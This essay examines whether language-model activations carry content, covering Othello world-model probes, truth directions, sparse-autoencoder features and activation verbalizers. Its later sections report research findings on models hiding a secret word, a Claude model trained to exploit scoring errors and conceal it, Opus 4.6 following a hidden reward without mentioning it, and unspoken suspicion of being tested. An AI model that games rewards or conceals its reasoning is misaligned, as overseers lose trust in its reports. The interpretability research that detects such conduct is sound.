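In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network with different labels. They labelled discs by whether they belonged to the current player (MINE) or the opponent (YOURS), rather than by colour. A linear probe using these labels classified 99.6% of the squares correctly, compared with 75% for a linear probe using BLACK and WHITE.

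The difference arises because players alternate, so a black disc is MINE on odd-numbered moves and YOURS on even-numbered ones. If the network encodes MINE along one direction, a linear probe for BLACK would have to reverse the sign of its weights between odd and even moves, but its weights are fixed.

Nanda and colleagues could also intervene more simply. To change a disc's owner, they added the direction for MINE or YOURS to the activations, which reduced the network's errors from 2.72 to 0.10 per position. To remove a disc, they added the direction for EMPTY, which reduced the errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

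The network did not always seem to use its representation of the board to find legal moves. From about the middle of the game, it often identified the legal moves at an earlier layer than the probes needed to decode the whole position. Yet changing the represented board late in a game still changed the network's predictions as expected. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several ways of finding legal moves and that only some of them use the board representation. An internal state can therefore have a content without contributing to every output that the content would explain.

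The result also holds for other networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game. They matched the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples, with a reported accuracy of up to 99%, and found that the models had learned very similar features.

### What the Othello network represents

These experiments attribute content to a system that has no natural language, so they don't presuppose that it understands English. Premise 1 of the circularity argument does not hold for them, because the listed moves are not sentences and nobody has to treat them as meaningful in the network's own use. The rules of Othello also set a standard of success by determining which moves are legal. By Williams's test, the network exploits a correspondence between its states and the board, because it predicts legal moves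 only when the two match.

However, the content still depends partly on the researchers. If we reflect the Othello board along one of its diagonals, so that A4 swaps with D1, every legal game becomes another legal game. In a network trained on randomly generated games, the state that we say represents A4 could therefore just as well represent D1. The researchers could tell which square each token stands for only because they knew the notation. The Paris state raised the same problem, but a few distances between cities may fit many maps, whereas the Othello board has only a few such reflections and rotations.

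Othello is also an unusually easy case, because the list of moves determines the position and a short computer program can work it out. The words "Canberra is the capital of Australia" don't determine whether the sentence is true, so a language model that represented this fact would have to represent something that its current input leaves open.

The researchers also supplied the candidate concepts. Li and colleagues had looked for BLACK and WHITE, the labels people use when they watch a game, and concluded that the network's representation of the board is essentially nonlinear. Nanda and colleagues call this a danger of "projecting our preconceptions" and add that the better labels make sense in hindsight, because the game is symmetrical for the two players.

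Their labels also imply more than the experiments support. Someone who has the concept MINE can ordinarily think of herself as the owner, but the probe shows only that the network distinguishes discs of the current player's colour from the other discs. A more neutral label, such as SAME COLOUR AS THE CURRENT PLAYER, would fit the results equally well without suggesting that the network has any conception of itself.

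### The search for a representation of truth

A representation of truth would be useful to evaluators because a model may state something false while its activations represent it as false. Marks and Tegmark mention research in which assistants gave more false answers to users whose biographies suggested little education.

*Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes an influential 2023 attempt by Azaria and Mitchell to read from a model's activations whether a statement is true. They recorded activations at five layers in each of two language models while the models processed true and false statements on six topics. They trained a probe, a small neural network with three hidden layers, on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it could not succeed just by learning facts about animals or chemical elements. Its accuracy was high, which suggested that the models represent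 whether a statement is true.

Their training statements did not contain the word "not". Levinstein and Herrmann added statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France" and "Penguins cannot fly". Accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, roughly chance, even when they trained the probe on some negated sentences. The probe had learned to detect something other than truth that correlated with truth in the original statements.

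A probe meant to detect truth may instead detect how probable the text is. "France" is the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is in", and it makes the statement true. But Marks and Tegmark found that "France" was still the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in", where it makes the statement false. In a large model, the correlation between the truth of a statement about a city's location and the probability of its text was 0.85, but for the negated statements it was −0.63. Someone who trains a probe only on the affirmative statements cannot easily tell whether it detects truth or probability.

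Marks and Tegmark therefore trained probes on statements and their negations. They also built texts that were neither true nor false, each ending in either the most likely next token or the hundredth most likely, to test whether a detector of probable text would do just as well.

To find where a model might represent whether a statement is true, Marks and Tegmark used a prompt that labelled some statements about cities TRUE or FALSE and ended with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They ran the model on the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago" and saved its activations. Then they ran the original prompt again, replaced one activation at a time with its saved counterpart, and measured how far this shifted the model's answer from FALSE towards TRUE. Replacing activations at the city's name had a large effect, as expected, and so did replacing those at the end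 of the statement and at its full stop, where the model has processed the whole claim. Marks and Tegmark concluded that the model likely represents truth in these later activations. By changing activations there, they could make models treat false statements as true and vice versa.

Marks and Tegmark found that in a model with 13 billion weights, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated along one direction, and those of the form "x is smaller than y" along the opposite one. In a model with 70 billion weights, both sets separated along a common direction. They suggest that larger models represent more abstract properties. A smaller model might represent only how closely two things are associated, as Beijing and China are.

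### Two directions instead of one

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain why a probe for truth can fail on negations. They describe the activation for a statement as the average for its topic plus two adjustments:

a ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

The average is μ. The number τ is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and p is 1 if it is affirmative and −1 if it is negated. The general direction t_G points from false to true for every statement. The direction t_P points from false to true for affirmative statements, but from true to false for negated ones. This gives four cases:

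| Statement | Truth | Difference from the average |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | true | t_G + t_P |
| Paris is in Spain. | false | −t_G − t_P |
| Paris is not in Spain. | true | t_G − t_P |
| Paris is not in France. | false | −t_G + t_P |

A linear probe trained only on affirmative statements will learn the direction t_G + t_P. Its score for "Paris is not in Spain" is the dot product of that direction with t_G − t_P, which is |t_G|² − |t_P|². If the two directions have the same length, this score is zero, as is the score for "Paris is not in France", so the probe cannot tell the two sentences apart. If t_P is longer, the probe labels the true sentence false and the false one true. Azaria and Mitchell's probe was not linear, so this is a simplified account of its failure, but it shows how a probe can score excellently on one kind of sentence and no better than chance on another.

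Bürger and colleagues found the general direction by training on affirmative and negated statements together. In their main model, the true statement scored higher along this direction in about 98% of pairings of a true statement with a false one. The direction also worked for statements joined by "and" or "or" and for German translations, none of which they had used in training. They found a similar pair of directions in models from several companies. A classifier based on the two directions was right 94% of the time, both on factual statements and on lies that models told in more realistic situations.

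The other direction, t_P, is called a polarity-sensitive truth direction, but what it represents is harder to determine. In the table, t_P is positive exactly when the statement would be true with any "not" removed. It is positive for "Paris is not in France", for example, because Paris is in France. It could therefore represent the truth of the claim that the speaker denies, or just a close association between Paris and France. The classifications are the same under any of these interpretations.

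Later work has examined where such directions come from and how far they can be trusted. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a very small network on texts in which true statements tend to appear together, as do false ones. For instance, a web page that gets one capital wrong may well get others wrong too. A network that tracks whether the text so far has been true can therefore predict the rest better. Their network memorised individual facts quickly and only much later learned to separate true from false along a direction. They found signs of the same pattern in larger models trained on ordinary text.

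This supports Goldstein and Levinstein's reply that representing the world could be a means of predicting text. But a network that learned this way would compare each new statement with what it had memorised. If nearly all its training texts repeated the same mistake about a capital city, the mistaken statement would probably end up on the side we call true.

Other recent papers are less encouraging. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) compares probes on original and altered versions of the same statements, and argues that representations of truthfulness depend on superficial resemblance. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports misleading correlations and failures on role-play. A chatbot playing a gullible quiz contestant says something false when it answers "Sydney", but a detector would be wrong to call this a lie.

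### True or widely believed?

Negated statements are easy to add to a dataset once someone has thought of them. Other properties, such as being widely believed, are harder to separate from truth, because a researcher can label only statements whose truth is settled, and people generally believe those. Suppose she has 1,000 labelled statements, and "true" and "widely believed" agree on 950 of them. The other 50 are either little-known truths or popular mistakes, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia".

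Suppose a truth probe is tested on 1,000 statements, and popular belief is correct about 950 of them. A probe that perfectly detected popular belief instead of truth would score 95%, which would look like an excellent result. The researcher should therefore report accuracy separately for the other 50 statements, where a perfect detector of truth would score 100% and a perfect detector of popular belief would score 0%. A probe that got the 950 right and 10 of the 50 would score 96% overall but would still match popular belief on the remaining 40.

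She also has to make sure that the model isn't mistaken about these 50. If it has picked up the common error that Sydney is Australia's capital, a perfect detector of its beliefs should mark that statement as true, and will be marked wrong if it is scored as a detector of truth. To choose suitable statements, she needs other evidence that the model has the correct belief, and the obvious evidence is that it answers "Canberra" when asked.

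An intervention can also test whether a direction represents truth or popular belief. If it represents truth, moving the activations along it should change the model's answer to "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?" but not its answer to "Do most people think that Sydney is the capital of Australia?" If it represents popular belief, the reverse should happen. The test works only on a model that already handles the two questions differently.

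Neither test excludes rivals that she has not thought of. Herrmann and Levinstein mention "accepted by the scientific community" and "true and easy to verify online", both of which would probably also agree with "true" on the 50 statements. Ruling out each new rival requires new statements on which it and "true" differ, and for some rivals nobody may be able to find any with an undisputed label.

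### Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions for belief

Because no single score can identify a belief, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that an internal representation should meet. The more fully a representation meets each condition, the more useful it is to treat it as a belief.

- Accuracy: what the probe reads from the activations should mostly be true, on topics where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
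- Coherence: the attributed beliefs should be roughly consistent, and they should survive rewording. A model that believes the cup is to the right of the dog should also believe the dog is to the left of the cup.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading the activations should work for cities, numbers, plants and other subjects.
- Use: the model should draw on the representation, in a way that suits a belief, when it produces its output.

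Requiring accuracy is a form of Davidson's principle of charity. Lewis would have asked only for beliefs that are reasonable given the evidence, but Herrmann and Levinstein think reasonableness is too hard to test in a model trained on much of the internet. They also want the beliefs to explain the model's success, which reasonable but false beliefs would not do.

Researchers can test coherence without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities a model assigns to "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. However, coherence is too weak on its own, because properties other than truth, such as "widely believed" and "true in the world of this novel", are also fairly coherent.

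They see some evidence against uniformity in Marks and Tegmark's finding of different directions for different kinds of sentence. They describe uniformity as a pragmatic condition, one that makes a representation useful to the people who study it. A model could track the truth piecemeal and fail this condition. They say such a model would have beliefs in a sense, but would lack a unified belief-like representation.

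Use is the hardest to test. In their example, someone asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple into the rain. A researcher then pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was apparently relying on that belief. But what a system does with a belief depends on its aims. An honest adviser and a liar both benefit from true beliefs, but they say different things. Friedman and Duede's worry about mere acceptance also applies, since a model could act on a claim without believing it.

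These conditions concern a model's attitudes more than the contents of those attitudes. They specify what it would take for the model to treat "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as true, but the researcher relies on her own knowledge of English to know what the sentence means. Herrmann and Levinstein explicitly set aside questions about reference and about how symbols connect to the world. Even if a representation met all four conditions perfectly, we would need a further reason to say that the model's belief is about Canberra rather than about the sentence being acceptable.

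### Features as concepts

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that parts of a model's activations can play the role of concepts. They start from features, which are directions in the space of activations that the model uses to tell inputs apart. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a very large set. A person or another model names the directions only after the autoencoder has found them, usually by looking at the texts that activate them most strongly.

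Their main example comes from research by Templeton and colleagues on Claude 3 Sonnet, which can process images as well as text. One feature responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages, to descriptions such as "the coloured bridge in SF", and to pictures of it. The feature activates most strongly only when the Golden Gate Bridge is present in the input, which suggests that it represents that bridge rather than bridges or famous landmarks in general. When researchers artificially increased the feature's activation, the model brought every conversation back to the bridge, and it answered a question about the most calorific food at McDonald's with "The Golden Gate Bridge itself."

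Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the model has a basic form of conceptual understanding, because it uses a single internal representation for very different descriptions and appearances of one thing. They add that the model learns a distinction only if it helps to predict text, so its features need not match our concepts, and many may have no interpretation. They also warn that sparse autoencoders may miss a model's real features or produce artefacts.

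The evidence that the feature unifies many inputs is strong, and its response to pictures suggests that it represents more than a word. Turning the feature up provides weaker evidence that the model has the concept GOLDEN GATE BRIDGE, since a person with that concept would not list the bridge as a food. The experiment shows that the feature can push the model's output towards the bridge, but a concept should also combine with others to form thoughts, including thoughts that deny something about the bridge or compare it with other bridges. A better test would change the feature moderately, or swap it for another landmark's feature, and check whether answers about location, colour and length all change to match. This would be closer to the test Evans proposed for words.

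Selective features can also affect a model's output less than their selectivity suggests. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied how GPT-2 small, a small, early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to". A sparse autoencoder produced features that responded strongly to one name and hardly at all to others. The model usually scored the right name 3.73 higher than the wrong one, and removing one of these features reduced that lead by 0.7. With fifteen such features removed at once, the model still chose the right name on 98% of the prompts. The most selective features tended to have less effect than the others.

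This study shows that a feature can respond to the right things while having little of the effect on the output that we would expect from a concept. When Munigety reworded the prompts, the features often responded as before, but their effect on the output was much weaker. A label that accurately describes what activates a feature may therefore be wrong about what the feature does. However, the study covers only one task in a small model, and it does not show that the bridge feature has no effect.

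### What interventions leave to the researcher

A researcher who trains a probe for truth must first read her sentences and label them true or false. If she reversed every label, the algorithm would find the same direction pointing the other way, and the new probe would score exactly as well on the reversed labels, because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). The activations show that the statements fall into two groups, but her labels identify which group is true. Methods that use no labels, and instead look for a direction along which a statement and its negation lie far apart, also leave open which group is true.

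Moving an activation one way makes Marks and Tegmark's model more likely to produce the token "TRUE", but this identifies the true end of the direction only for someone who knows what "TRUE" means. An observer who knows no English could record that adding a certain vector makes one token more likely than another after certain strings. This fact about the model doesn't depend on what anyone calls the vector, but she would have had no reason to group those strings together.

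Interventions therefore remove one kind of dependence on the researcher. A probe alone might detect a pattern that only she uses, but if changing the activations has the predicted effect, the model uses the pattern too. The evidence is also not circular, as long as she treats the output "TRUE" only as a string and not as the model's verdict. But it does not explain why the pattern should have one content rather than another that predicts the same effects.

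An observer has more evidence in the case of Othello, because she can check whether a move is legal without reading a sentence. For ordinary text, Ravfogel and colleagues' experiment suggests a possible starting point. An observer who knew no English might notice two groups of statements, with statements in the same group tending to occur together. She might then guess that the larger group is the true one, since people mostly write what they believe. This would apply the principle of charity to a collection of texts instead of a speaker. The guess could be wrong if the collection were mostly novels, and it would not tell her what any of the statements meant.

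She can also test a feature for a concept like GOLDEN GATE BRIDGE without reading any text. She can sort photographs by whether they show the bridge and check whether the feature responds to the ones that do. If the model can also choose pictures, she can turn the feature up slightly and see whether the model chooses the bridge more often. Photographs can't show the difference between a true sentence and a false one, so a study of how a model represents truth has to use sentences or something else that can be true or false, and somebody has to know what they mean.

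## Using a language model to put activations into words

A probe can detect only what its training labels cover. To learn what else an activation contains, researchers increasingly have a language model, called a verbalizer, describe it in ordinary sentences. They don't have to guess the right concepts in advance, but they depend on the verbalizer's command of English, and the verbalizer is often a copy of the model they are studying.

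### Reading an activation with the model's own vocabulary

The logit lens is the method that relies least on linguistic competence, and it needs no verbalizer. After its last layer, a language model multiplies the final activation by a table of weights with one row for each token, which gives every token a score. The logit lens applies the same table to an activation from an earlier layer. If that activation is (1, 2) and the rows for "Paris", "Lyon" and "river" are (1, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0.5), the scores are 3, 1 and 0. The model's usual formula turns these scores into probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%, and the researcher writes down "Paris".

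This tells her roughly which token the model would favour if it skipped its remaining layers. But a model may encode the same thing differently in different layers, so the lens often produces meaningless lists for early ones. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published a correction in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer, they measured how small changes to an activation affect the final activations at the same position and later ones, and averaged the results over a thousand texts. The average is a matrix J, and their Jacobian lens is

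token probabilities = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

Here h is the activation, W is the table of weights, "norm" rescales the result, and "softmax" turns scores into probabilities. The logit lens uses the same formula without J.

The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers the lens showed "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They also swapped the direction for "France" with the one for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the right answer for China each time. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the expected answer came first 76 times, or 101 times when they doubled the strength of the change. The swaps worked best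 for countries and worst for numbers.

This is close to the test Evans proposed for words, because changing one component changes many different answers in the appropriate way. An observer who knew no English could check the result by typing "China" in place of "France" and seeing whether the model produces the same strings as it did after the exchange. So the evidence doesn't depend on the model understanding either word. But it leaves open whether the direction is about the country or only about its name.

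### Asking a model what an activation means

When a language model labels the features found by a sparse autoencoder, it receives only the texts that activate them most strongly, not the activations. Its labels therefore describe those texts, and any competent reader could have written the labels. The features with neat labels may also capture only a small part of the information in an activation. Munigety found that fifteen features in GPT-2 small that responded to particular names accounted for 31% of the variation in the activations, compared with 99.7% for all the features together.

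SelfIE and Patchscopes put the activation itself into a language model, called the verbalizer. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes how they work. A researcher might run the target model on "the Eiffel Tower" and save the activation at the last token. She then gives the verbalizer a prompt, such as a question about the name of a city, that contains a placeholder. She replaces the verbalizer's activation at the placeholder with the saved one and lets the verbalizer continue the text. If it writes "Paris", she takes the saved activation to carry information about Paris.

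A copy of the target model can serve as the verbalizer without further training, whereas a different model first needs a mapping between the two models' activations. Either way, the researcher relies on the verbalizer to interpret both her question and an activation that it did not compute from its own input. The usual scoring for Patchscopes is generous because it gives the verbalizer dozens of attempts at each question. Researchers insert the activation into each of the verbalizer's layers in turn and count a success if any of the resulting answers contains the right word.

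LatentQA trains the verbalizer to answer questions about activations. Its training data include conversations in which the assistant is instructed, for example, to talk about quantum mechanics or act like a pirate. The verbalizer receives activations from the conversation and a question about how the assistant behaves. Researchers know the right answer because they know the instruction.

### How an Activation Oracle works

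Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, turned LatentQA into a more general tool. An Activation Oracle is a copy of the target model with some added weights, which training adjusts so that it can answer many kinds of questions about activations. To find out whether a film review is favourable, for example, a researcher would proceed as follows:

1. She runs the target model on the review and saves the activations that one layer computes for several tokens.
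2. She writes a prompt for the oracle that contains the number of the layer, a placeholder for each saved activation, and the question "Is this a positive sentiment?"
3. After the oracle's second layer, a program adds each saved activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder.
4. The oracle continues the text, and she reads its answer.

The formula for the third step is

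h′ = h + |h| · v / |v|

where |h| and |v| are the lengths of the two activations. The added part points in the direction of v but is as long as h. Activations from different layers, which can differ greatly in length, therefore affect the oracle to a similar degree.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three types. Some were the LatentQA conversations. Others came from seven existing classification tasks, which the researchers reworded as yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the ones that produced the activations. This last task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples. But an oracle trained on labels for whether statements are true can pick up the same confusions from them as a truth probe can.

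One test used 20 models trained to play a guessing game called Taboo. Each model gave hints about a secret word, such as "moon", but never said it. The oracle received the target's activations for prompts that did not contain the word, and it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside a model. In another test, the target followed coded instructions that it had learned to keep secret, and the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of this kind. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, however, the oracle did worse than a method that made the target complete a phrase such as "The secret is", without looking inside the model.

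In the Taboo test, the oracle had learned only from the original model, before anyone gave that model a secret word, so nothing in the oracle's weights connects a particular target with "moon". If the oracle names the right word more often than a guesser would, the information must have come from the activations. Many other tests of verbalizers don't have this advantage.

### Whether the words come from the activation

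Suppose the target is given the text "the United States", and a verbalizer that receives its activations outputs that the country's currency is the dollar. The target may have retrieved this fact. Or the verbalizer may have obtained only the country's identity from the activations and supplied the currency itself. Li and colleagues tested whether verbalizers convey privileged information, which they define as information we can get by inspecting the target's internal states but not by prompting the target.

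A first test gave a model only the original text and the question, without the activations, and compared its answers with those of Patchscopes and a verbalizer trained on LatentQA. The questions covered six subjects, including currencies, athletes' sports and the constellations of stars. With Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights), the trained verbalizer and the model that had only the text both averaged 64% correct, while Patchscopes averaged 38%. With a second model, text alone gave the best average. A high score on these questions therefore doesn't show that a verbalizer reports anything about the target beyond the text the target was given.

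Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to reconstruct the target's input from its activations. They gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary copy of Llama and asked it the same questions. This copy scored higher than the trained verbalizer on four of the six subjects. A verbalizer could therefore succeed by working out what the input said and answering from its own knowledge.

Their third test used facts that the target had been trained on and the verbalizers had not. The researchers invented people, gave them home countries, favourite foods and other attributes, and trained the target on their biographies. In one version the attributes suited the names, in another the researchers shuffled the attributes, and in a third they made up the attributes as well as the people. The table shows how often each method named a person's country correctly.

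| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | Trained on LatentQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country suits the name | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| Shuffled countries | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Invented people and countries | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The score of 72% is weaker evidence than it seems that the verbalizer was reading the target's knowledge, because the score drops sharply when a name no longer indicates the country. When the verbalizer was given activations from the target that had learned the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the target had learned.

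The reverse test, in which the researchers taught the invented facts to the verbalizer but not to the target, is more worrying. A verbalizer that reported only the target's knowledge should have failed, yet the one trained on LatentQA named 45% of the favourite foods correctly. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, because the people shared a fairly short list of foods. But an evaluator who saw only the answers would have wrongly attributed knowledge of those facts to the target.

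These results concern small models and earlier verbalizers, and the verbalizers may not be the only cause of the zeros. When Li and colleagues let a verbalizer learn invented facts that the target had also learned, a linear probe trained on the target's activations did about as well as the verbalizer, and neither did very well. The activations may not have contained much of this information in an accessible form. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles can recover biographical facts that a model learned in training and that do not appear in its input. Better training may therefore solve part of the problem, but a test still has to show that the verbalizer could not have supplied the answer itself.

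In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that training an oracle on a model's own activations can make it worse at reading that model. They trained 20 models to play a game in which each hid one of five words. Among models that were trained only on the game and would give hints, an oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word 94% of the time. An oracle trained on a model that hid a different word named it 71% of the time, and one trained on a model that hid the same word named it only 35% of the time.

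Bersia and Gaintseva report that probes could still find the word inside the oracle when it was missing from the oracle's answer. Possibly the oracle learned to ignore traces of the word because they were present in all of its training examples, whatever the right answer was. Models trained to refuse questions about their secret were harder for every oracle, and the differences were smaller. Still, the result for the other models shows that a concept's absence from an oracle's answer is poor evidence that the target lacks it.

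### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) avoids this requirement by checking a description against the activation it describes. A natural language autoencoder consists of two models that start out as copies of the target. The verbalizer receives one activation and writes a description of fewer than 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only the description and produces a reconstruction of the activation. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its error and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

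If h is the original activation, ĥ is the rebuilt one and h̄ is the average of all the activations, the fraction of variance explained is

FVE = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

The numerator measures how far the rebuilt activations are from the originals, and the denominator measures how much the originals vary. If these averages are 3 and 10, the FVE is 0.7. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always produced the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

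Plain copies of the target make poor autoencoders because they have never processed inputs in which an activation from a later layer takes the place of a word. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read short texts and describe what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of each one. They first trained both copies on these descriptions, which gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Joint training then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The autoencoder's style of description and its initial mapping from activations to content therefore come from another model's reading of English.

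### How a false description can give an accurate reconstruction

Suppose the verbalizer writes "Lyon" when the activation comes from a text about Paris, and vice versa. If the reconstructor has learned the same swap, it will rebuild the activations just as well as before, but the descriptions will be wrong. The formula only compares the original activations with the rebuilt ones, so it doesn't measure whether the descriptions are correct.

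Training can drift toward a private code. In early experiments without Opus's descriptions, some verbalizers began to produce garbled text while their FVE went up. To look for a private code in the finished autoencoders, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so the reconstructor mostly relied on something that survives translation, as ordinary meaning does. But the exchange of Paris and Lyon would survive translation too. Ruling it out requires comparing the descriptions with the texts that produced the activations.

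The researchers found many false claims when they made this comparison. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than names and quotations. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more reliable than claims that appeared once. Removing a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one. But false claims on a related subject helped, presumably because the name of the wrong chronicle still points the reconstructor towards Korean history. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as the FVE rose.

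This check works only for claims about the input. There is no text against which to check a claim that the model suspects a trick, for example. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used the reconstructor to change the model's activations. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number but included a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward, though the reward did appear in the autoencoder's descriptions. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, rebuilt the activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change of the same kind. The original behaviour was fragile, and they could not reproduce it on the public version of the model. Still, the experiment shows that the descriptions had identified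 something that affected the answer.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues tested the released autoencoders for four open models on word analogies such as "Paris is to France as Tokyo is to Japan". For this one, they would add the activations for "France" and "Tokyo", subtract the one for "Paris", and give the result to the verbalizer. Its descriptions named the fourth word of the analogy 80 to 87% of the time and hardly ever mentioned the subtracted one. They named the fourth word nearly as often in analogies where the verbalizer never mentioned it when given only the activation for the third word.

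No text produced these combined activations, so the verbalizer could not have succeeded by recovering an input. It responded to the direction of the activation. But it may have detected only TOKYO and COUNTRY there and inferred "Japan" from its own training, in which case part of the description would again come from the verbalizer.

### A copy of the target or an independent model

Using a different model from the target as the verbalizer would make it easier to tell which model's knowledge a description contains, but such verbalizers have worked badly so far. When Li and colleagues trained another company's model to read Llama's activations, it got none of the currency questions right, while a copy of Llama with the same kind of training got 79% right. Most researchers therefore use a copy of the target model as the verbalizer.

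Whether this makes their conclusions circular depends on what they use the description for. Any description relies on the reader's English to state a conclusion, which is harmless. If the description is meant to support a claim about the target, a researcher doesn't have to trust it just because the copy produces English. She can treat it as a string and check how often it matches a secret she planted. Bersia and Gaintseva's first oracle is a good example. It was a copy of the model from before anyone gave it a secret, so it could not have had any information of its own about which word was secret.

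A verbalizer that starts as a copy of the finished target would not pass that test as clearly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude that had learned from made-up documents about an Oxford study of systematic errors in how AI companies score their models' answers. Its developers had also trained it to exploit these errors and hide that it was doing so. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned the errors, and sometimes the study. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of this model, and the researchers acknowledge that it had implicit knowledge of the documents. The result is enough for an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned, whether the words came from the activation or from the verbalizer's own knowledge, but it doesn't establish that a particular activation was about the study.

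A copy of the target can't help explain how the target understands words such as "capital", because the copy can describe an activation as being about capitals only if it has the competence that needs explaining. An independent verbalizer would avoid assuming the target's competence, but it would only pair each activation with an English sentence. That pairing doesn't tell us what gives the activation its content, which is the same limitation Dummett found in translation manuals.

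Verbalizers are much more useful for discovery. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one of these conversations, the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model started to write it, and before the user said anything that pointed to Russia. This led the researchers to suspect that some training prompts had been translated into English while their answers had been left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples, so their conclusion no longer depended on the descriptions being true.

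### What a model says about its own states

A researcher can also ask the target what it is thinking. She doesn't need to build a verbalizer, but she relies on the target's own competence and honesty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a model questioned later can draw new conclusions from the whole conversation, so its answer may describe a suspicion it did not have at the earlier point.

*Verbalizable Representations* tested self-reports by adding known concepts to a model's activations. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 that they might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it noticed. The model named the added concept in most trials. For example, it named lightning when they added the direction for "lightning" while it was processing this message. The researchers had written the start of its reply, which claimed to have detected a thought, so the model had to name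 the thought but not decide whether there was one. The result is good evidence that the activation caused the word, and an observer could establish this without assuming that the model knows what a thought is.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators often read it to find out why a model acted as it did. This too assumes that the model means what it writes, and the reasoning can be incomplete. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran Opus 4.6 on 16 standard tests. On ten of them, the autoencoder's descriptions suggested in more than 5% of the transcripts that the model suspected it was being tested. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned such a suspicion. When the researchers made the test questions more realistic, the descriptions suggested suspicion less often or equally often, as we would expect if they tracked a real suspicion. But this method uses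 English descriptions to correct English reasoning, and the verbalizer that writes the descriptions often makes false claims.

### States that a model uses but does not report

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research on verbalizable representations, compares language models with the human brain. People can describe an image that comes to mind, but not the brain activity that adjusts their posture. The researchers wanted to know whether models have a similar division between what they can report and what they use but cannot report.

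The researchers recorded Sonnet 4.5's activations as it was about to answer requests such as "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracted the average for a hundred other concepts. They split the remainder into a first part built from a few of the Jacobian lens's directions for words and a second part containing everything else. The first part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. Just before it answered, they changed its activations to those for another sport. Changing only the first part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they changed only the second part with equal strength.

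The model still uses information that it does not report. In one experiment, researchers swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French. When asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. So the state that determined its answers about the language was different from the one that kept it writing in Spanish.

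An interpreter who relied on the model's answers would say it believes the passage was French, while its writing shows that it is sensitive to Spanish. She could describe this as two conflicting beliefs. It seems more accurate to say that the model has a false belief about the language and a skill that doesn't depend on that belief, much as a speaker can follow a rule of grammar while misstating it.

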